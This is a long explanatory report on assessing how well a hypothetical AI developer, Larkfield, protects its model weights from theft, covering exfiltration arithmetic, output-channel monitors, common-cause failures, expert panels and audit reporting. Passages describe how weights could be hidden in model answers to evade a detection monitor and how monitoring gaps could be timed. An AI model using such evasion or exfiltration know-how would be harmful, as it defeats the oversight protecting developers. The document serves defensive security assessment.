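The fourth claim would still pass every test. Its conditions let at most 223.2 GB leave in 180 days, and that limit protects Larkfield as long as thieves cannot compress the weights more than about 4.5-fold. A machine learning specialist has to judge whether a criminal group with $1 million could compress them further than that and pay for the extra training.

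### When slowing down helps the thief

The 24-hour average is also questionable. Brown and colleagues use nearly the same model, in which the probability that the theft succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. They calculate *T* by dividing the size of the compressed weights by the amount that thieves can hide each day in answers to accounts the thieves control. They keep *p* fixed "for simplicity".

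A slow thief is more likely to be caught when the chance of detection is fixed, but never sets off an alarm that has a threshold.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for weights hidden in a model's answers, and finds that its detection rate varies with the attack and the model. Against a crude attack, the monitor typically raised the alarm within the first 15 answers. A better-informed attacker could choose to hide data only where the model was almost equally likely to pick either of two words. Detection then depended on how fast the data leaked and how the model normally behaved, and a careful attacker could leave the monitor with little to detect.

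Larkfield's risk depends heavily on whether it would notice a slow leak. Suppose thieves can hide stolen data in only a tenth of the permitted traffic, so a 250 GB copy takes 694 hours, or 29 days. If Larkfield takes an average of 24 hours to detect the leak, they have practically no chance of finishing. If the leak is too faint for Larkfield to notice, they are almost certain to finish with five months to spare. The assessor has to send disguised data out of Larkfield's own system and see whether anyone notices, because refining the calculation can't show which case applies.

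A strict enough cap on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights over the network even if nobody noticed the attempt. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they use. Larkfield's present limit doesn't give this protection, because it lets about 15.6 TB leave in 180 days, enough for dozens of compressed copies of the weights. To keep the total below 250 GB over the same period, Larkfield would need a cap of about 16 kilobytes per second, shared by all its customers, which is roughly 2,700 words a second before compression. The paper argues that developers could tolerate tighter caps because text compresses much better than weights do.

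### Failures with a shared cause

Detection can also fail completely. Suppose there is a 2% chance that monitoring detects nothing throughout an attempted theft, perhaps because a software update broke it and nobody noticed. Thieves then have at least a 2% chance of finishing undetected, however slow the network is. For a 1 TB copy at 10 Mbit/s, this raises their chance from about 0.01% to about 2.01%. Even if Larkfield spent millions on slowing the connection further, it could reduce that chance by only about 0.01 percentage points.

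When monitoring is blind 2% of the time, the assessor needs to look at when the gaps occur. If monitoring drops out for a few seconds every few minutes, thieves who need 222 hours gain almost nothing. But a single gap totaling 2% of 180 days would last 86 hours, and thieves could copy 250 GB at Larkfield's limit in 69 hours. A bribed employee who knew when the gap would begin could make their success nearly certain.

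The same problem affects any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of several layers. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one failure in a thousand. This is correct only if the layers fail independently. If one event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, disables all three 2% of the time, the chance that they all fail is about 2.05%. That is about 20 times higher, but an assessor who tested the layers separately would see no difference, because each still fails 10% of the time.

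Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and it is especially serious in security because attackers deliberately look for shared causes, such as a single switch that controls both sensors.

RAND's benchmarks call for more independent layers at each level from SL3 upwards, and the layers' independence is the hardest part to verify. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. Using two suppliers would not help if one engineer set up both devices with the same weak password.

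Larkfield's assessor can look for shared causes by asking the same questions about every pair of controls:

- Can one person or account change both?
- Do they run on the same machines or depend on the same supplier?
- Would one outage disable both, or lead staff to suspend both?
- Do both rely on something that nobody has tested?

The last of these matters most at Larkfield. The limit on outgoing data and the alarm help defend four of the six routes, but their value depends on the assumption that a usable copy takes up at least 250 GB. If a usable copy can be smaller, the protection weakens on all four routes at once.

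### Are the numbers invented?

A sceptical security engineer might object that nobody knows whether Larkfield would notice a disguised theft after 24 hours, after 24 days or never. Few thefts of model weights are known, so there is little data for estimating a rate. Putting a guess into an exponential formula produces a figure that looks precise, such as 0.01%, and a manager may remember the figure but forget that it came from a guess. Attackers also adapt, so even a good estimate from past attacks might not apply to the next one.

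The usual reply is that a verdict without numbers relies on the same guesses but hides them. Someone who calls Larkfield's monitoring "strong" has also assumed that staff will notice a theft in time. The calculation forces them to state how soon, and others can then disagree. The Frontier Model Forum describes the use of *sensitivity analysis* in models of the risk that remains after safeguards. Analysts change one input at a time to learn which ones most affect the result. For a disguised 250 GB copy at Larkfield's limit, it looks like this:

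| Change to one assumption | Chance that thieves finish before staff can stop them |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| Staff respond in 2 hours instead of 12 | 6% |
| Average detection time is 48 hours instead of 24 | 30% |
| Compression is sixteenfold instead of fourfold | 80% |

The exact percentages are not very reliable, but comparing them is useful. Faster response alone would not bring Larkfield below 5%, and uncertainty about compression matters more than uncertainty about how quickly staff react. The assessor can therefore spend more of its remaining time on compression.

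The assessor can also replace some guesses with measurements. Copying speed and response time are easy to test. To test detection time, the assessor could arrange 20 disguised leaks of harmless data without telling the security staff. If the average detection time is 24 hours, as estimated, staff should notice about 13 of the leaks within a day. If they notice only two, the estimate is far too low.

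The reply fails if the model leaves out something important. Adjusting the detection time in the original calculation would not have revealed that monitoring might be broken for the whole attack, because the formula had no term for that possibility. An assurance case can help because reviewers can challenge an assumption in words before anyone knows how to quantify it. The IAEA's draft allows evaluators to use expert judgment where tests are impossible and data are scarce.

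Mathematical proof would avoid guesswork for some narrow claims, such as that a program never releases a key without two approvals. But a proof about a program cannot show that every copy of the weights is protected by that program. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing such proofs ninth in importance for AI security.

### Reaching a verdict on partial evidence

An assessor will rarely have complete evidence on every route. It needs rules for dealing with the gaps, preferably agreed before the results are in, so that neither side can adjust them to get the answer it wants:

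1. Give each route its own verdict, and make the overall verdict no better than the worst of them.
2. Distinguish "not shown" from "insufficient". The first means that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The second requires evidence that the named adversary would succeed too often.
3. If a necessary condition fails, stop weighing the rest of the evidence on that route. No number of clean log entries can then change the result.
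4. Count an untested control as absent. The developer can supply the missing evidence if it wants credit for the control.
5. Treat controls as a single layer until someone has checked that they don't share a cause of failure.
6. Vary each important assumption over its plausible range. If the verdict changes, either test the assumption or call the route "not shown".
7. When the evidence supports a narrower claim, state that claim exactly. "Safe against thieves who can compress the weights up to fourfold" is more useful than "reasonably safe".

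Suppose Larkfield's assessor applies these rules to the following results:

| Route | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A copy outside the three authorised places | The assessor's search found none, and the weekly scan found all 20 dummy copies | Shown, for copies like the dummies |
| An employee's own access | Two people approved all 600 openings, but after a genuine approval only the limit and alarm stand in the way | Not shown |
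| A stolen laptop | The red team spent 90 person-days trying to reach the separate network and failed | Not shown, with some evidence in Larkfield's favour |
| The public service | The red team ran out of time after 15 person-days | Not shown |
| A tampered update | The limit, alarm and staff passed every trial, but only against copies of 250 GB or more | Not shown |
| A stolen drive | Every drive is encrypted, and all keys are at another site | Shown |

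All five claims have passed and every route has a claim, so Larkfield has met the condition for sufficiency it agreed with the assessor. But the evidence supports a favourable verdict on only two of the six routes. The condition was too weak because it treated passing the claims as proof that the objective had been met.

Larkfield could fairly complain if the assessor now added requirements and failed it for not meeting them. The assessor should report that Larkfield met the agreed condition, then explain separately why that doesn't show the objective was achieved. The overall verdict is "not shown" rather than "insufficient", because nobody has demonstrated that a criminal group could compress this model sixteenfold or break in through the public service.

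Larkfield can address the compression problem without waiting for that demonstration by lowering the alarm threshold from 1 GB to 0.3 GB a day and cutting its response time from 12 hours to 2. Thieves could then take 54 GB over 180 days without setting off the alarm, and another 7.2 GB between setting it off and staff cutting the connection. The total of 61.2 GB is just below the 62.5 GB they would need after sixteenfold compression. Staff would have to handle more false alarms, and the assessor would still need the disguised leaks to test whether the alarm detects stolen data.

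## Weighing agreement among experts

Four of Larkfield's six routes ended with the verdict "not shown". Larkfield might try to make up for the missing evidence with a letter in which five security experts agree that its measures are sufficient. The letter would be evidence, but its strength would depend on facts that such letters tend to leave out.

### What to ask about the letter

| Question | Why the answer matters at Larkfield |
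|---|---|
| Who chose the experts, and who paid them? | Larkfield could have picked people who had praised its security before |
| How many declined, or dropped out? | Five signatures out of five invitations mean more than five out of 20 |
| What did they see? | Experts who read only the policies can't know whether the two-person rule was on |
| What exactly did Larkfield ask? | "Is this good practice?" is a much easier question than "Would ten criminals with $1 million fail 95% of the time?" |
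| Did they answer separately? | Four people may have deferred to the first one who spoke |
| What did anyone who disagreed say? | A dissenter may have described a way in |

The letter's strength as evidence can depend heavily on how many experts Larkfield invited to sign it. Even if only 30% of qualified experts would call Larkfield's security sufficient, asking 20 chosen at random would give it about a 76% chance of finding at least five willing to sign.

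People also drop out for innocent reasons. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an online code review experiment. Of the 472 people who opened its welcome page, about 146 remained after the researchers removed those who didn't finish, skimmed the review or admitted that they hadn't taken it seriously. Because the paper gives the starting number, readers can judge whether the exclusions were fair.

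The wording of the question affects what reviewers look for. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they focus on when reviewing code, only nine mentioned security. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always consider it. In the experiment with 472 visitors, many developers who had missed a flaw found it after the researchers warned them about it, though 60 still couldn't. An expert whom Larkfield asks for "general comments on the architecture" may therefore have no view on theft of the weights, so the expert's silence on the subject doesn't mean approval.

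### How much competent reviewers miss

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: cross-site scripting (planting code in a page that other people open), cross-site request forgery (tricking a user's browser into sending a command) and SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query). None of the developers found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. So experience and the number of flaws reported aren't reliable signs of a good reviewer.

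A later experiment, reported in *Defying the Odds* (2024), had a worse result. Its 35 participants reviewed smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain) written for the Solana network. Seven found at least one vulnerability, and nobody found them all.

Both experiments used small pieces of code, whereas Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a real university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours' work. The ten found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, with individual totals ranging from 3 to 13. Most of the group found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The individual totals add up to 69, an average of 1.4 finders per vulnerability. A developer that hired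 only one of these people would have learned of at most 13 of the 49.

An assessor can use this kind of overlap to estimate how much reviewers have missed. Suppose two people separately review the source code of Larkfield's approval system. The first finds ten flaws, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 40% of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. Together the two reviewers found 14, so about six remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers will find the easy flaws. It is also worthless if one reviewer saw the other's list first.

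Experts who know about the same flaw may still disagree about how serious it is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard, rates severity from 0 to 10 and should give the same result whoever applies it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several parts of the score inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a severity rating different from their own earlier one. Most participants regarded the system as inconsistent, yet 80% considered it useful. CVSS seems useful for deciding what to repair first, but it would be a poor basis for a claim that "five experts rated the remaining flaws as low".

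ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents that Lin and colleagues built, worked on the same university network and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid, but when it ran on a different model, only six of 11 were. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Larkfield's assessor could reasonably add such a system as another reviewer, as long as a person reproduces every finding.

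People who rely on an AI tool to point out security problems have done less well. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 programming sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that the AI's code let any user edit another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether anything else was wrong. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), Amro and Alalfi found that an automated reviewer often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mostly on style and typos. Much stronger models have come out since, so that result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. But if all five of Larkfield's experts use the same tool, they may miss the same problems.

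### Private estimates, then discussion

The usual remedy for deference is to have people answer before they talk. In the Delphi method, experts send their estimates and reasons to a coordinator, who returns an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their estimates. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion. In Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, the organiser recruits a diverse group, and each member studies the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate. The members then compare the estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. Each member gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* calls the protocol a modified Delphi procedure.

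At Larkfield the question would be: "What is the chance that the criminal group in the objective obtains a usable copy of the weights in one attempt of up to 180 days?" Five specialists might answer like this:

| Expert | First private estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud systems | 3% | 12% |
| Hardware | 2% | 4% |
| Insider threat | 4% | 4% |
| Physical security | 3% | 3% |
| Machine learning | 30% | 25% |
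| Average | 8.4% | 9.6% |

In the discussion, the machine learning specialist explains that thieves might compress the weights sixteenfold. The cloud specialist realises how easily thieves could hide a compressed copy of 62.5 GB in the responses sent to customers, and raises their own estimate. The others know little about compression and barely change theirs.

If the five experts had started with a meeting, and a well-known hardware expert had opened it by saying "about 2%", the machine learning specialist might have said 10% and dropped the subject. The assessor should keep the first column because it records what the experts thought before they could influence each other. If an expert moves a long way towards the group's opinion without a new argument, that is a warning sign.

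A protocol like this can be tested on questions whose answers later become known. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, asked them about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and compared their estimates with what happened. Larkfield's panel won't find out whether 9.6% was right, but it could predict how many of the assessor's 20 disguised leaks Larkfield's staff will notice within a day, and have the answer in a few weeks.

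IDEA is one of several protocols for structured expert elicitation. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five protocols for health care decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, and found no prescriptive guidance on how to use them in that field. AI security assessors have no standard protocol either, so they should settle on one before collecting any estimates and state which one they used.

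### Weighting experts by their record

A plain average gives the best and worst experts the same influence. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead tests the experts before combining their answers. Alongside the questions that matter, they answer calibration questions from their own field. The experts don't know the true answers to these, but the organiser does or will learn them. They give their answers as ranges. For example, an expert might be 90% sure that a certain bank's security staff took between 2 and 40 hours to notice a simulated attack.

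*An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) explains that the method gives each expert two scores. *Statistical accuracy* measures whether the true answers fall inside an expert's ranges as often as they should. With ten questions and 90% ranges, about one answer should fall outside. Three outside could easily be bad luck, since an accurate expert would have three or more outside about 7% of the time. The same expert would have seven or more outside only about once in 110,000 tries. The *information* score rewards narrow ranges, because a range like "between one minute and a year" will usually contain the true answer but is too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a set threshold.

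If the test gave Larkfield's machine learning specialist 60% of the weight, the insider specialist 20%, the cloud and physical specialists 10% each, and the hardware specialist none, the panel's estimate after discussion would rise from 9.6% to 17.3%.

The test is worth having because many experts fail it. According to *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used those applications to check whether weighting experts helps. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 32 of 33 cases when scored on the same questions that had set the weights. Because that comparison favors weighting, they also set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the panels on the rest. Weighted panels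 still did better in 26 of 33 cases, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if weighting made no difference.

On the questions held back, the weighted panels reached only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones. They won overall because they were about twice as informative, meaning that their ranges were narrower. That is a good tradeoff for many purposes, but when an assessor is deciding whether model weights are safe, false confidence usually does more harm than vagueness. The case for weighting experts equally is therefore stronger than it appears from the score of 26 to 7.

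Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the weights would hold up on new questions, looked at 14 earlier studies and found that weighting did better in nine, too few to rule out chance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether experts should be weighted at all. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that their evaluation ignored the extensive public data on how experts had performed. His objection is fair, although he invented the method and co-wrote the main study supporting it.

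For Larkfield, the hardest part would be finding suitable calibration questions. Each panel in the 33 applications answered between 7 and 17 questions. An assessor could take some from old penetration tests or published investigations of break-ins, but someone good at predicting how fast staff notice a simulated attack may be bad at predicting how far a model will compress. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding". With five experts and a limited budget, a careful IDEA exercise with equal weights might be the better choice.

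The method of combining experts' estimates also affects the result, whatever the weights. If one expert puts the chance of theft at 1% and another at 99%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is about 10% and the harmonic mean is about 2%. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges, a common shortcut, amounts to taking a harmonic mean of their probability distributions. This shortcut produced overconfident results and failed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level in 18 of the 33 applications.

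### Measuring agreement

"The experts agreed 90% of the time" sounds impressive, but people who approve nearly everything will agree by accident. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two experts each rate 20 of Larkfield's controls as adequate or inadequate. They both approve 18, and each rejects one that the other approves, so the observed disagreement is 2 in 20, or 10%. Of their 40 ratings, 38 are "adequate" and 2 are "inadequate". Two ratings drawn at random from those 40 would differ about 9.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.097, or about −0.03. The experts agree on 90% of the controls, but their ratings give no evidence that they can identify the same inadequate controls.

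A high alpha would show that the two experts apply the same standard, but that standard could be wrong. If both believe that a usable copy of the weights takes up at least 250 GB, they can reach an alpha of 1 and still misjudge every route they assess using that figure.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that agreement is only loosely connected to accuracy. Nine AI models answered three sets of 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.55 and 0.58 on all three sets, but the accuracy of the models' majority vote ranged from 72% to 89%. On the hardest set, the models were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of those (9%). If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong only 0.01% of the time.

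### Five experts who count as one and a half

Averaging several opinions helps because one person's errors partly cancel another's. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable, the variance of each one's error is *v*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. For *m* fully independent experts it would be *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

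*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For five experts whose errors correlate at 0.6, that is 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | Five experts count as | Twenty experts count as | Upper limit, however many join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation really is 0.6, Larkfield would gain almost nothing by raising the number of signatures from five to 20.

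The 0.6 is only an illustration, but it is plausible for experts who trained at the same agency, worked for the same firm or use the same checklist. The developer's own briefing is also a source of shared error, and it is easy to overlook. If Larkfield tells all five experts that it has only three copies of the weights, and none of them checks, they will all miss any fourth copy.

Researchers have measured the correlation between errors mostly in AI models, because measuring it requires thousands of answers to questions with known solutions. Kohli's nine models, from seven families, counted as about two independent models. The 21 models in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, counted as about 2.6. The errors of those 21 models correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

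In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that stronger judges can share more of their errors. On one test, three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models voting alone. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

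People may do better than models. Kohli also calculated an effective number of between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, which implies that their errors overlapped less than the models' errors did. But these annotators were reading short texts, and specialists who share the same training may make more similar errors.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) hints at a shared blind spot among professional security auditors. It compares 23,818 findings from public audits with real thefts. Flaws that let someone manipulate prices made up 4.3% of the findings but a much larger share of the money lost. Auditors may tend to miss these flaws, or the flaws may be rare but very expensive when exploited. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

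Weighting the votes does little to make up for a panel's lack of independence. Kohli tried established weighting methods, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. An assessor has to address the problem when it recruits the panel, by finding people with different training and letting them gather some of their own facts.

### Rules for reaching a decision

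Larkfield's panel still has to turn its estimates into an answer. Four rules for doing this are common, and they give different results for the same five experts. An expert counts as approving if their estimate is 5% or less.

| Rule | On the first private estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Sufficient, 4 to 1 | Sufficient, 3 to 2 |
| At least four of five | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
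| Unanimity | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Veto for a reasoned objection | Not sufficient until someone answers the point about compression | The same |

Majority voting works poorly here because three of the five votes contain almost no information about compression. The physical security specialist, for example, assessed locks and drives but did not examine compression, so that 3% is weak evidence against the machine learning specialist's view.

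Unanimity avoids that mistake, but it lets one stubborn person block a sound system for ever. Under the reasoned veto, an objection counts only if the objector names a route, describes what the thieves would do and proposes a test that would change the objector's mind. For example, "Thieves could compress the weights sixteenfold, and I would withdraw this if the compressed model turned out to be useless" counts. The assessor should still record objections that don't meet this standard, such as "I have never trusted rented data centres". Somebody other than Larkfield and the objector should decide whether the answer to an objection is good enough.

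A simple model shows the risks of each rule. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of approving weak security and a 10% chance of rejecting good security, and that tests eliminate four in five mistaken objections and no correct ones. In the third column, each expert's overall chance of approving weak security is still 30%, but 20% of the time all five share a blind spot and approve together, which makes their errors correlate at about 0.6.

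| Rule | Passes weak security, independent errors | Passes weak security, shared blind spot | Rejects good security, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16% | 21% | 1% |
| At least four of five | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Unanimity | 0.2% | 20% | 41% |
| Veto for a reasoned objection | 0.2% | 20% | 10% |

When the experts' errors are independent, the choice of rule matters a great deal, and the reasoned veto does best unless rejecting good security is very harmful. When the experts share a blind spot, all four rules pass weak security about a fifth of the time, because no rule can use an objection that nobody on the panel thought of.

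Hossain and colleagues tested voting rules on AI judges and found that none of their fixed rules was best for every pattern of shared error. They suggest choosing a rule by trying it on examples with trusted answers. On eight new sets of questions, this procedure chose plain majority voting every time. Majority voting is reasonable when mistakes in both directions are about equally serious and every judge has seen the whole question, but neither condition holds for Larkfield's panel.

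### Why one working attack outweighs the panel

A claim that security is sufficient covers every route an attacker could take, including those nobody has thought of. Expert approval makes the claim more likely to be true, by an amount we can estimate. In the model above, an expert approves good security 90% of the time and weak security 30% of the time, so one approval multiplies the odds that the security is good by three. Five independent approvals would multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. With the shared blind spot, all five experts approve good security 59% of the time and weak security 20% of the time, so their unanimous approval multiplies the odds by about three, the same as approval from one expert.

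One successful attack by the red team disproves Larkfield's third claim, even if 50 more experts sign off on it. The experts who approved the claim failed to think of something, as most reviewers do, which doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

Somebody has to reproduce an attack before it takes precedence over a panel's judgment, because five of the 11 vulnerabilities that one version of ARTEMIS reported in Lin and colleagues' test were invalid. The attack also has to be within the named adversary's means. If the team succeeded by guessing a code when it had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the success is compatible with Larkfield's 5% limit, and the team should try again. Experts can usefully argue about these questions because they can all examine the particular attack.

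This also suggests that the panel could settle its dispute by having the machine learning specialist compress a copy of the model sixteenfold on Larkfield's own machines, retrain it somewhat, and see whether it still works. If it does, the other four opinions about what thieves could steal no longer matter. If it doesn't, the result favours Larkfield but is less conclusive, because a different specialist might have succeeded.

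### When there is no record of failures

Expert opinion can go wrong in many ways, but so few thefts of model weights are known that there is no accident record to use instead. Colson and Cooke write that experts in these studies answer questions that existing data and models cannot adequately answer. Scientists have applied the classical model to the volcano on Montserrat and to ice sheets, and *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 publication on information security risks.

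An assessment without experts still relies on judgment, because someone has to decide which attack routes to test and how capable a criminal group with $1 million is likely to be. A structured expert panel at least records whose judgment each figure reflects.

People develop expertise through feedback, but those who protect model weights get very little of it. A surgeon learns within days whether an operation worked, while a security engineer whose model was stolen last year may still think the defences held. The assessor should therefore trust experts more on the parts of the problem where they have had feedback. An insider threat specialist who has investigated dozens of bribed employees can say how colleagues usually noticed, but has no comparable experience to support an estimate that the overall chance of theft is 4%.

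Larkfield's assessor could therefore ask each expert to estimate the quantities they know about, such as how many hours staff would take to notice a disguised leak, and use those estimates in the calculation instead of a single overall guess. When a trial later measures one of these quantities, the assessor also learns which of the five experts to believe about the quantities that haven't been measured.

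## Writing the report and deciding when it expires

Larkfield passed the tests of all five claims, but its assessor reached a favourable verdict on only two of the six routes, and the expert panel still disagrees about compression. The assessor's report has to convey all of this, because saying only that Larkfield passed all five tests would mislead almost every reader, even though it is true.

### The parts of the report

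Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, audit reports would share a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A report on weight security needs a few more parts:

| Part | What Larkfield's assessor would write |
|---|---|
| Objective | At most a 5% chance that ten criminals with $1 million, or one insider, steal a usable copy within 180 days |
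| Scope | The weights of one model in three places; training code and leading state intelligence services fall outside |
| Period | The 180 days to 30 June |
| Access | Received: live settings, original logs, supplier bills, site visits. Refused: copying the weights, which affected no claim |
| Methods | Sample sizes, 20 dummy copies, a red team with 150 person-days that started from a laptop |
| Findings | High: a usable copy may be smaller than the controls assume (open). High: a flaw in the approval system (fixed on 1 June) |
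| Verdict on implementation | All five claims passed, but the approval flaw existed for part of the period |
| Verdict on sufficiency | Shown on two routes, not shown on four |
| Dissent | The machine learning specialist puts the chance of theft at 25%, because thieves might compress the weights sixteenfold |
| Validity conditions | The facts that must stay true for these verdicts to hold |

The report needs separate headings for the two verdicts because a reader who sees only one will assume it covers both questions. It also needs to define severity in terms of the objective, since experts rate the same flaw differently. "High" could mean that the flaw alone might let the named adversary obtain the weights, and "medium" that it removes one of several defences.

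A developer will be most tempted to trim the parts of the report on refused access and dissent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) has a good rule for access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as it works, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. The safest rule for dissent is to let the dissenter write that passage.

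The assessor should also identify exactly what it examined. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it tied its opinion to the version dated 11 February and promised an updated review if later changes materially affected that opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence behind another opinion, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from Anthropic's public text. METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers know which they have to take on trust.

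### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors express their conclusions in four standard forms, which a security assessor can borrow:

| Opinion | What it means in a financial audit | Example for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | "Larkfield's controls operated as described throughout the 180 days to 30 June." |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific problem | "Larkfield's controls operated as described, except for a flaw in the approval system that it fixed on 1 June." |
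| Adverse | Problems are so serious and widespread that the accounts mislead | "Larkfield's controls do not achieve its objective, because we moved enough harmless data out unnoticed to make up a working copy." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence for an opinion | "We give no opinion on whether Larkfield's controls achieve its objective, because our evidence does not settle four of the six routes." |

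Larkfield's results support a qualified opinion on implementation and a disclaimer on sufficiency. Readers can easily mistake a disclaimer for mild approval, so the assessor should add that nobody should rely on Larkfield's claim to have met its objective.

A qualified opinion is more useful on whether security measures have been implemented than on whether they are sufficient. If some measures are missing, the findings on the others may still be useful, just as a company's accounts may be when a financial auditor doubts the value of one warehouse. But a thief needs only one route to the model weights, so an opinion of "sufficient, except for break-ins through the public service" is of little use to anyone who wants to know whether the weights are safe.

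Security opinions are also harder to compare than financial audit opinions, because companies in the same country mostly follow the same accounting rules, while each AI developer writes its own security objective. An unqualified opinion against a weak objective may be worth less than a qualified one against a demanding objective, so the opinion should always appear beside the objective.

### Who reads which version

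A report usually needs two versions because some evidence must stay confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an approach in which evaluators see the confidential material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summarised or redacted version for everyone else.

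Larkfield's assessor should deliver the full report directly to the board. If it went through the managers who run security, they could soften or delay it. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

A full report would help an attacker steal the weights, and the assessor's copy may be the easiest to reach. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Larkfield could keep the most dangerous pages, such as the red team's log, on its own premises, where directors and the regulator could read them.

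### What makes a redaction fair

A fair redaction removes what would help an attacker and leaves the verdict and its limits. Applied to Larkfield's report, the test gives these results:

| Passage in the full report | Public version |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounds when more than 1 GB leaves in 24 hours | Remove the figure; keep the result that the alarm sounded in every trial |
| Names of the 40 employees who may open the weights | Remove the names; keep the number |
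| The limit on outgoing data fails if thieves compress the weights more than about 4.5-fold | Remove the figure; keep the statement that the verdict depends on an unconfirmed assumption about compression |
| The red team ran out of time on the public service | Keep |
| The security team had known about the approval flaw for two months | Keep |

The compression passage is the hardest because the sentence that limits the verdict also reveals how small a copy thieves need. Removing only the number solves most of the problem. If the public version said that the red team had attacked the public service but omitted that the team ran out of time, readers would assume that the defences had held. That is a reason to keep the passage even if Larkfield argues that it would attract attackers too. The last passage is embarrassing but no use to a thief once Larkfield has fixed the flaw.

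Readers also need to know when a redaction matters. METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of some reports to tell readers whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its key claims were removed without any note in the text. That is tolerable if the claims are still there, though readers have less evidence to judge them by.

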